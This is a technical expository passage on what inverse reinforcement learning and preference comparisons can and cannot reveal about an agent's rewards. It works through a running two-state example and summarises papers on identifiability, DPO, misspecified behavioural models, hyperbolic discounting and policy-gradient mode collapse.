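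A greedy agent gives less information in each environment. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed in 2016 that if the reward depends only on the state, an observer can find a greedy agent's reward up to a shift and a positive scale by watching it in several suitably chosen environments. The running example shows why a series of tests can reveal the relative sizes of reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. As γ falls, a greedy agent in A switches from "go" to "stay" at γ = 1/3, where the two options tie. The reward for staying in A must therefore exceed the reward for going by exactly a third of the amount by which the reward for staying in B exceeds it. The tie plays the same part as the lottery that makes an agent indifferent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

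### Environments in which one policy is enough

A task with a time limit can provide the necessary variety by itself, because the agent has fewer steps left after each action. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied which time-limited environments allow an observer to recover the rewards of an entropy-regularised agent.

Weak identifiability means that the observer can recover the difference in return between any two paths from the same starting state, while strong identifiability means that the observer can recover every reward up to one uniform constant. Weak identifiability always holds if the transitions are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state. Such an agent takes each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of its return (when β = 1 and the entropy bonus is not discounted),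 so the difference between two paths' log probabilities equals the difference between their returns.

Random transitions can prevent even weak identifiability. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every next state is equally likely whatever the agent does. If every state gives the same reward except one, which gives 10 more, the agent can't reach the better state more often, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random. It would do the same if all states gave equal rewards.

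Strong identifiability requires paths that are varied enough to separate the rewards along them. It doesn't hold in the environment where the agent must alternate between A and B, because every path from A visits B at the same times. Raising both rewards in B equally therefore adds the same amount to every return. Cao and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for deterministic environments. The agent must be able to stay in its starting state for a step and to reach every other state within d steps, and the task must last at least d + 1 steps. Their result also assumes that the reward for an action doesn't change over time and that the observer knows any reward given at the end.

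The running example meets this condition with d = 1, so two steps should be enough. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 starts in A, takes two actions and gets nothing afterwards. At the last step only immediate rewards matter, so its log-odds are −1 for "go" against "stay" in A and −3 for "back" against "stay" in B. At the first step, the log-odds of "go" are −0.132. The increase of 0.868 is half the amount by which the soft value of B exceeds that of A with one step left, so that amount is 1.735. Each of these soft values is the reward for staying plus a bonus that the observer can calculate from the log-odds at the last step, 0.313 in A and 0.049 in B. The reward for staying is therefore higher in B than in A by 1.735 + 0.313 − 0.049 = 2, to within rounding, which leaves only a uniform constant unknown.

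In an endless task, restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also be enough to recover reward differences. Suppose each step from A gives x and each step from B gives y, whichever action the agent takes. For a Boltzmann agent, "go" is worth 0.5(y − x) more than "stay", so if it goes with probability 0.731 and β = 1, then y − x = 2. Cao and colleagues work out exactly when this kind of recovery is possible and give a test for whether any state-only reward fits a policy.

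### Comparing pieces of behaviour

Instead of watching an agent act, a researcher can show someone two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. In the usual model, the probability that the person chooses the first is

exp(βG₁) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. Skalse and colleagues work out what such answers determine if the researcher has unlimited data and knows β. The result depends on which pieces of behaviour the person can compare.

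A fragment is any finite sequence of steps. It can start in any state and have any length, including zero. Comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, with no free constant. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. In the running example with β = 1, a person prefers staying in B for one step to the empty fragment with probability 0.953. The log-odds of that preference are 3, which is the reward for the step.

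Researchers don't usually ask people to compare a video clip with no clip. Comparing clips of different lengths could also determine the constant. When γ = 0.5, adding c to every reward adds c to the return of a one-step clip and 1.5c to the return of a two-step clip. But this works only if the person treats the shorter clip's missing step as worth exactly 0. If all clips have the same length, the constant cancels out of the comparison, which is the problem Knox and colleagues found in tasks that can end.

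A whole trajectory, in contrast, starts in one of the task's initial states and never stops. Potential shaping changes its return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so comparisons cannot detect a potential that has the same value in all initial states. If the agent always starts in A, Φ(A) and Φ(B) can take any values, and the researcher learns no more about the four rewards than from a Boltzmann policy. If it can also start in B, the person can compare staying in B forever, which has a return of 6, with staying in A forever, which has a return of 2. Then Φ(A) must equal Φ(B), and only a uniform constant remains undetermined.

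The choices of a person who never makes mistakes reveal the order of the returns but no probabilities. For fragments, Skalse and colleagues show that how much this order reveals about the rewards depends on the environment. In some environments, it determines the rewards up to a positive scale, while in others the order stays the same if any increasing function that keeps zero at zero is applied to the rewards. The running example belongs to the first group because staying in A for two steps, which returns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, ties with going to B and staying there for one step, which returns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. "Go" and "back" also tie with the empty fragment, so their rewards must stay at 0, and the first tie then requires the reward for staying in B to remain three times the reward for staying in A.

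If the person can also rank lotteries over whole trajectories, the rewards are determined up to positive scaling and shaping by potentials that are equal in all initial states. Scaling multiplies every trajectory's return by the same positive number, and the shaping adds the same constant to every return, so this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in another form.

| Data in the running example | What remains undetermined |
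|---|---|
| One Boltzmann policy | V(A) and V(B) |
| Boltzmann policies with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 | A uniform constant |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from A | Φ(A) and Φ(B) |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from A and from B | A uniform constant |
| Noisy comparisons of single steps | A uniform constant |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | A positive scale |

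Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone, unless one is at least as informative as the other. For instance, the error-free order of fragments determines the rewards except for their scale. A Boltzmann policy with known β determines the scale, because the advantage of "stay" in A must be −0.5, but it does not determine the state values. Together they determine all four rewards.

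Comparisons can also remove the ambiguity behind the transfer theorem. If "go" sometimes fails, a person can compare a successful attempt with a failed one, which reveals the reward for each outcome separately. S′-redistribution would change the person's answers. But if the door always worked during data collection, there is no recording of a failed attempt, so its reward is still unknown.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

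Developers of language models often collect comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. If r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ as

exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Adding any number f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x multiplies all the terms by exp(f(x)), which cancels, so no amount of such data can reveal f(x). The number can be different for every prompt, which makes it a state-dependent shift with the prompt as the state.

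Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this freedom to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had required a separate reward model. The best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀ is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

where 1/β is the weight of the penalty (which the paper itself calls β) and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

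r(x,y) = (1/β) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x)

Z(x) takes a lot of compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore puts the first term into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model to predict people's choices, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents this link between rewards and optimal policies as the method's key idea.

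Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 2.5 and 3, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.708 and 0.292. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives −0.122 and 0.378. These values are the original rewards minus log Z(x) = 2.622, so they still differ by 0.5. A second prompt would have a different Z(x), so its rewards would fall by a different amount.

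Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent one member of every set of rewards that differ only by prompt-dependent constants, namely the member for which Z(x) = 1. They also prove that all members of a set lead to the same best policy, so this restriction doesn't harm a model that gives one answer to each prompt. The constant can still affect training by reinforcement learning. Without the log Z(x) term, the policy gradient may have high variance, for the same reason that it does with a bad baseline.

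The constants matter if a developer uses the reward for something other than choosing between answers to one prompt. For instance, if a rule blocks every answer with a reward below 2, the arbitrary constant for each prompt affects which answers are blocked. The constants can also matter in a conversation, where one answer influences the next prompt. If the developer adds up the rewards over several turns, a large constant raises the value of reaching that prompt, just as changing both rewards in B changed the value of going there.

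### Limiting the worst-case loss

More data may be unavailable, and the remaining rewards may still disagree about what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of rewards that fit the data, which they call the feasible set. For each option x, they find the loss L(r,x) that it would cause if r were the true reward, and they choose the option whose largest loss is smallest:

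minₓ max_r L(r,x)

The resulting number also measures how informative the data are. If it is too large, the data are not informative enough for the intended use, and the observer should collect more.

Suppose an observer has seen the Boltzmann policy in the running example and must now choose for the agent in front of the jammed door. With no limit on the rewards, V(B) − V(A) could be any number, so the loss has no upper limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 5, the recovery formulas allow the reward for "stay" to be anywhere from 0.67 below the reward for "go" to 2 above it. The agent repeats its choice forever, which doubles these differences. Always staying therefore loses at most 1.33, while always pushing the door could lose 4. Pushing a quarter of the time lowers the maximum loss to 1.

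Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) had already developed an imitation-learning method that hedges between possible rewards instead of trying to identify the right one. Lazzati and Metelli extend the worst-case approach to other uses of a learned reward and to several kinds of data. They show that when the goal is to output a reward function, the safest one may lie outside the feasible set and so fail to explain the data it was learned from. This is because the safest reward is a kind of centre of the feasible set, and a set need not contain its centre, as with a ring.

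Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between the two.

One example of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left, and Alice's true preference for the first over the second is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL calculated that this preference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Its estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of about 1.64.

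The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment also used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test how well the algorithm works with estimates from limited data. The paper does prove that the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bound is guaranteed only if the true reward belongs to the feasible set. If the observer has the wrong model of how the feedback arises, the true reward may lie outside the set and the loss can exceed the bound.

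## When the observer has the wrong model of how the agent chooses

Every inference so far has relied on a behavioural model, a rule that connects an agent's rewards to its policy. The observer knew, for example, that the agent applied Boltzmann sampling with β = 1 to optimal action values with γ = 0.5. In practice, the observer has to guess these details. Some wrong guesses do little harm, but others can reverse the conclusion about what the agent wants.

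### A wrong inverse temperature

Suppose the agent in the running example has β = 1 but the observer assumes β = 2. The log-odds depend only on the product of β and the value differences, so the observer infers advantages that are half their true size. If moving between the states gives a reward of 0, the inferred rewards are 0.5 for staying in A and 1.5 for staying in B, instead of 1 and 3. This is a positive scaling, so the best policy is still to go to B and stay there.

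The error matters when the observer combines the inferred rewards with a quantity measured on another scale. Suppose a toll of 0.8, in the agent's true units, will soon apply to going to B. Going is then worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 from staying in A forever. Using the halved rewards, the observer values going at 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and staying at 1, and so wrongly advises the agent to stay. Similarly, if two people have the same rewards but one chooses more erratically, an observer who assumes the same β for both will conclude that the erratic person cares less about everything.

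Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the observer's model still allow it to infer a correct reward, using two standards of correctness. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann sampling meets the weaker standard as long as the agent gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest. An epsilon-greedy agent does both. With ε = 0.1, its log-odds of choosing the better action are 2.94 in both states, so the observer wrongly infers that the two possible mistakes are equally bad but still identifies the best actions. An entropy-regularised agent may not give the optimal actions the highest probability. In the earlier example, one action leads to the goal by one route and the other by four. If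 the single route returns 0.5 more than each of the others and β = 1, the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.71, and the observer concludes that this action is the better one.

Under the stricter standard, the observer can be wrong only about β. The agent's β may depend on its rewards, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose β is 1 in A and 0.5 in B, and the observer assumes it is 1 in both. The observer then infers that "back" is worse than "stay" in B by 2.25 instead of 4.5. Consider two policies that start in A. The first always stays there, and the second goes to B but steps back on 30% of its turns in B. The second policy has the lower true return, 1.83 against 2, but the inferred rewards rank it higher.

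The stricter standard gives the same result for an observer who assumes an entropy-regularised agent. This observer can be wrong only about the weight of the entropy bonus. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can tolerate no error in that assumption, even under the weaker standard, because this observer reads the set of optimal actions directly from the policy.

### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

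Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities cannot be sure of meeting either standard. The result for discount factors holds if potential shaping leaves the assumed policy unchanged and the agent's action affects the next state somewhere in the environment. The result for transition probabilities holds if S′-redistribution leaves the assumed policy unchanged. Both transformations leave optimal, Boltzmann and entropy-regularised policies unchanged.

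Skalse and Abate show that even a small error in γ or in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the reward with a distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are opposites. However small the error in γ or the transition probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee that this distance stays below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

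The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.49. One of the reward functions that fit the policy under this assumption is:

| A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49 | −51 | −104.5 |

With γ = 0.49, the state values are 0 in A and −100 in B, and the advantages match the observed ones. With the true γ of 0.5, staying in B forever is worth −102, so going there from A is worth 49 − 51 = −2, while staying in A forever is worth −1. An agent that uses these rewards with the correct discount factor therefore stays in A.

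This result depends on an extreme choice among the rewards that fit. The error in γ changes the best action only if the observer picks a V(A) more than 50 above V(B), and the original rewards all lay between 0 and 3. An observer who knows roughly how large the rewards are can rule out such cases. The theorem shows that a small error in γ does not by itself guarantee a good inference, but many inferences made with such an error will still be good.

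A large error about the environment can mislead the observer even when no rewards are extreme. Suppose the door between A and B has jammed and the observer doesn't know. The agent stays in A with probability 0.731, because pushing the door achieves nothing. An observer who believes the door works concludes that the agent prefers A to B, and would advise it to stay in A even after someone repairs the door.

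Small errors in the measured policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model prevents this, but their proof uses rewards close to zero. If we divide all the rewards in the running example by 100, the agent goes from A with probability 0.501, and a measurement error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the apparent preference. Skalse and Abate consider such small rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them by assumption.

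### Agents whose preferences change over time

A discount factor of γ reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion for each extra step of delay. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps ahead has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a person's preferences can change as a reward approaches.

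*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership and k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

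An agent can deal with this reversal in several ways. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home and so doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each agent. For the naïve and sophisticated versions, the policy determines the rewards up to a form of potential shaping that changes every action value in a state by the same number. These are the action values the agent itself uses, calculated with its own way of discounting.

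The freedom that remains is enough to hide whether exercising is a good idea. These two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-naïve policy:

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both, buying appears to be worth 1 more than going home, and exercising 1 less. With β = 1, the agent buys with probability 0.731 and then exercises with probability 0.269. Suppose an adviser wants to help this person using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. With the original rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the adviser should encourage it. With the alternative rewards, it is worth −1. The behaviour doesn't show whether the person is failing to do something worthwhile or likes buying memberships and dislikes exercise.

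Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. If the agent's actions can affect which non-terminal state comes next, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the adviser's γ equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step ahead (0.5 in the gym example). Even then, the problem still occurs in some environments if the agent's later weights don't follow the powers of γ.

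Treating exponential discounting as the correct standard is a judgement about what is good for the person. Someone could argue that the hyperbolic weights are part of what the person wants. The theorem doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that an observer who wants to correct for the person's impatience can't work out the correction from behaviour alone.

### Maximisers, minimisers and rule-followers

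The observer could try to infer the behavioural model together with the rewards instead of assuming it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why behaviour alone isn't enough for this. The paper represents the agent's way of choosing as a planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

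A greedy agent in the running example goes to B and stays there. Each of the following combinations explains this perfectly:

| Planner | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the return | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Minimise the return | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Go in A and stay in B, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimise the immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

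This ambiguity is worse than an unknown constant or positive scale factor, neither of which changes the ranking of outcomes. Replacing R with −R reverses the ranking, so the agent's goals look like the things it most wants to avoid. A helper who chose the wrong sign would try to keep the agent out of B.

A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R make the same choices in every environment, so observing the agent in new environments doesn't distinguish them. A rule-follower can also make these choices if its rule covers every environment.

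When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Applying the planner to the rewards gives the policy, so the program for any combination that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The rule-follower's program is close to this minimum because it contains only the policy and the number zero. The planners that use only immediate rewards are also close, because we can build their rewards from the policy by giving 1 or −1 to each action the policy takes.

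The minimiser's description is only two minus signs longer than the maximiser's, so simplicity can't clearly separate R from −R, however complicated the agent is. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider correct is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes.

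The conclusion about R and −R doesn't rely on the conjecture, but it depends on how large a difference in length counts as negligible. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. An observer could therefore prefer the maximiser because it is simpler. But this preference would depend on the choice of programming language, and no further observations of behaviour could strengthen or correct it.

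### Assumptions, other evidence and learned biases

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the observer must make what they call normative assumptions, about what rational behaviour looks like or which rewards are likely. Inverse reinforcement learning has always relied on them. For example, a Boltzmann model with a positive β assumes that better actions are more probable, although reversing the sign of β and of every action value would give the same probabilities. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that people share such assumptions.

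Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and expect to win, judging his hand from the cards on the table. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose, judging his hand from his confidence. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

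If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her estimate is high or when it is low. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret that behaviour we would again have to make assumptions about her rationality.

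In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an observer can learn a person's biases from data if it makes some weaker assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when the student actually misjudged how long the work would take.

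The team simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were too confident or too cautious about their moves succeeding. Half of them also made random mistakes. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 policies, on the assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid. The team then inferred the rewards and measured how well an optimal agent would do with them:

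| Observer's approach | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without known rewards or an initial assumption of near-optimal planning, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

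Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learning the biases helped less than approximating planning with a neural network hurt. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that modelled a near-optimal agent, the result for optimal demonstrators rose from about 87% to 98%. Their detailed results support this conclusion only for demonstrators that made no random mistakes. For the five biased demonstrators in that group, the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9%, and the planner learned from known rewards scored between 81.0% and 91.8%. For Boltzmann demonstrators with no other bias, the exact planner scored only 8.7%, against 91.4% for the learned one. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

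A bias can make an agent's rewards easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns where that reward is.

### Judging by future value instead of reward

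A similar error can occur when people compare segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each segment. But someone comparing two positions in a chess game will probably think about who will win. Capturing the queen looks good because it makes winning more likely, but a learner that assumes summed rewards may treat capturing queens as a goal in itself.

Suppose state A in the running example has an extra action, "finish", which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Finishing at once is the best plan, so V(A) = 10. A person who judges each step by its reward plus the discounted value of what follows would score "finish" at 10 and "stay" at 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Staying forever has a return of only 2 under the real rewards, but if a learner treats these scores as rewards, the return becomes 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12. That is more than the 10 for finishing, so the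 agent never finishes.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by the sum of its advantages. Treating advantages as rewards is often harmless because it is a case of potential shaping. But the advantages depend on the person's beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a segment that moves left. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, would infer a large reward on the left.

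They propose that people instead compare the bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in a segment plus the value that the person expects from its final state:

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The learner estimates r and V together. A person's mistaken belief about the left edge appears in V and does not affect r.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, a reward function must represent the person's preferences over endless futures, compared in the limit as γ approaches 1. Second, the person must compare segments by imagining how each would continue under some fixed policy and transition probabilities, which may be wrong but must give the same long-run state frequencies wherever the continuation starts. Then, if r and V together reproduce all the person's preferences between segments, r ranks endless futures correctly.

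One such r is the original reward minus the average reward in the imagined future, so a wrong belief only shifts r by the same amount in every state. The condition on state frequencies ensures that the shift is uniform. If different starting states led to different long-run averages, the amount subtracted could differ between states.

To separate r from V, the learner also needs segments that start in different states. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward and subtracting Φ from V changes a segment's score by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its first state. If all segments start in the same state, this change cancels in every comparison.

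Marklund and Van Roy tested the method in a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner. They simulated two people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The people compared short random paths. After about 15,000 comparisons from either person, the typical error in the estimated rewards was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger expected future values slowed learning because they obscured the effect of the rewards. Comparing paths with the same final state helped, since V then cancels.

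Marklund and Van Roy also work out whether a learner with unlimited data recovers a suitable reward when it assumes the wrong kind of judgement:

| What people actually compare | Learner assumes summed rewards | Learner assumes advantages | Learner assumes bootstrapped returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantages | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
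| Bootstrapped returns | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model can handle summed rewards because they are the special case in which V is zero everywhere, but a learner that assumes advantages cannot. In the original running example, a person who compares only immediate rewards prefers "stay" (reward 1) to "go" (reward 0) in A. A learner that treats this preference as a difference in advantage keeps the agent in A.

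The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how real people judge. Marklund and Van Roy point to earlier work on learning from human preferences, in which the learned rewards seemed to reflect future rewards. This suggests that real people think ahead, but doesn't establish whether they compare advantages, bootstrapped returns or something else.

### What a trained policy's log-probabilities measure

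An observer may also want to infer the rewards a system was trained on. If a language model's log-probability for one answer is 5 higher than for another, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies the rewards differ by 5. Turner and Einhorn argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that policy-gradient training can push these log-probabilities apart forever, even if the reward difference is small and fixed.

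In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of 0.5. After each completion, the model adds the estimated advantage (the reward minus the current value estimate) to the logit of the word it chose. The value estimate starts at 0 and then equals the most recent reward.

| Step | Completion | Estimated advantage | Log-odds of "wedding" | Probability of "wedding" |
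|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |

Each time the model switches from one word to the other, the log-odds rise by another 0.5. Turner and Einhorn attribute the endless growth to the changing value estimate, which keeps making "wedding" look better than expected. Some commenters on the post instead blamed the learning rate or a lack of exploration.

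We can test this by giving the model the correct value estimate. If p is the probability of "wedding", the correct value is 0.5 + 0.5p, so the advantage is 0.5(1 − p) for "wedding" and −0.5p for "party". The log-odds then rise on average by

p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p)

per step. With the changing estimate, the log-odds rise by 0.5 whenever the two latest words differ, which happens with probability of about 2p(1 − p), so the average growth is the same. The commenters are therefore right that unstable value estimates aren't the cause. But Turner and Einhorn are right that the growth never stops, because p(1 − p) is always positive.

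The growth becomes very slow. If every update has the average size, the log-odds take about 160 steps to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The final probabilities depend on both the length of training and the reward difference, so an observer who sees only those probabilities can't separate the two effects.

With three options, the policy does not preserve even the relative sizes of the reward differences. Suppose "meeting" is a third completion with a reward of 0, so the rewards are equally spaced at 1, 0.5 and 0, and all three words start with the same probability. With correct value estimates, the log-odds of "wedding" against "party" keep growing, but those of "party" against "meeting" approach log 2 ≈ 0.69. As "party" and "meeting" become rare, each use of "party" lowers its logit half as much as each use of "meeting" lowers its own, so the two logits fall at the same rate when "party"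 is twice as common.

Turner and Einhorn propose replacing the state value in the update with the action value of the chosen word. Once the model predicts the reward for "wedding" correctly, choosing it again produces no update. In the example, the logits stop at 1 and 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of 0.622. If the action-value estimates have a learning rate of α and start at zero, the total change in each logit is the reward divided by α, so 1/α acts as the inverse temperature. A constant added to both rewards cancels, as in Boltzmann sampling.

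Their experiment gave less clear results. A small neural network repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. With the standard algorithm, PPO, the network learned to alternate almost immediately. With the new update, it kept mixing its moves, but the results varied across 10 trials. Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy was drifting towards choosing uniformly at random, in which case its log-probabilities wouldn't track the rewards either.

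A more established way to stop the growth is to add an entropy bonus. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the log-odds of "wedding" against "party" settle at 0.5/0.1 = 5, and with three words the equal reward gaps produce equal log-odds. Training without the bonus also passes through log-odds of 5, after about 160 steps, so the observer has to know how the system was trained and whether training had converged.

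If developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, the observer must also subtract the reference log-probabilities, as DPO does. After convergence, this gives β times the reward differences between whole answers to the same prompt. It doesn't do the same for individual words within an answer, because their log-probabilities reflect soft action values, which include the rewards the model can still obtain by choosing the rest of the answer well.

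## Whether behaviour reveals a boundary between good and bad

Suppose an observer knows the rewards in the running example only up to a constant added to all of them. The agent goes to B and stays there, receiving a reward of 3 per step. If we subtract 4 from every reward, staying in B gives −1, staying in A gives −3 and each move between them gives −4. The agent behaves as before but receives only negative rewards, so the observer can't tell from its policy whether B is good, neutral or just the least bad option.

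People do seem to feel a difference between something being bad and it being worse than an alternative. Most would say that a toothache is bad in itself, as well as worse than having no toothache. Since human brains appear to learn partly from rewards and punishments, it is puzzling that the mathematics of reward has no neutral point. *Judgments often smuggle in implicit standards* points out that a judgement such as "not good enough" compares some property with a threshold, even if the speaker never mentions one. A policy in an endless task shows only how options compare, so any threshold has to come from somewhere else, such as how the agent learns or how it is built.

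### Positive and negative rewards during learning

One answer to the puzzle is that positive and negative motivation do not differ fundamentally. If every reward is positive, a simple policy-gradient learner tends to repeat everything it tries. But its action probabilities must sum to 1, so the action with the highest reward eventually crowds out the others. On this view, adding a constant to every reward affects only the noise in the updates, and therefore how fast the learner learns.

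The feeling of neutrality might then come from a built-in baseline. Learning is less noisy when rewards are centred near their usual level, so evolution may have set this baseline near the average reward in our ancestors' environment. People adapt imperfectly when their circumstances change, so the baseline may be badly placed for modern life. This is a hypothesis about human evolution, and results about policy gradients cannot confirm it.

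The claim that an agent eventually chooses the best action describes the end result of learning. Proofs of convergence usually assume that the agent tries every action in every state many times. A person or a robot experiences only a tiny part of the world and has to guess about the rest, so an added constant can change behaviour for a whole lifetime.

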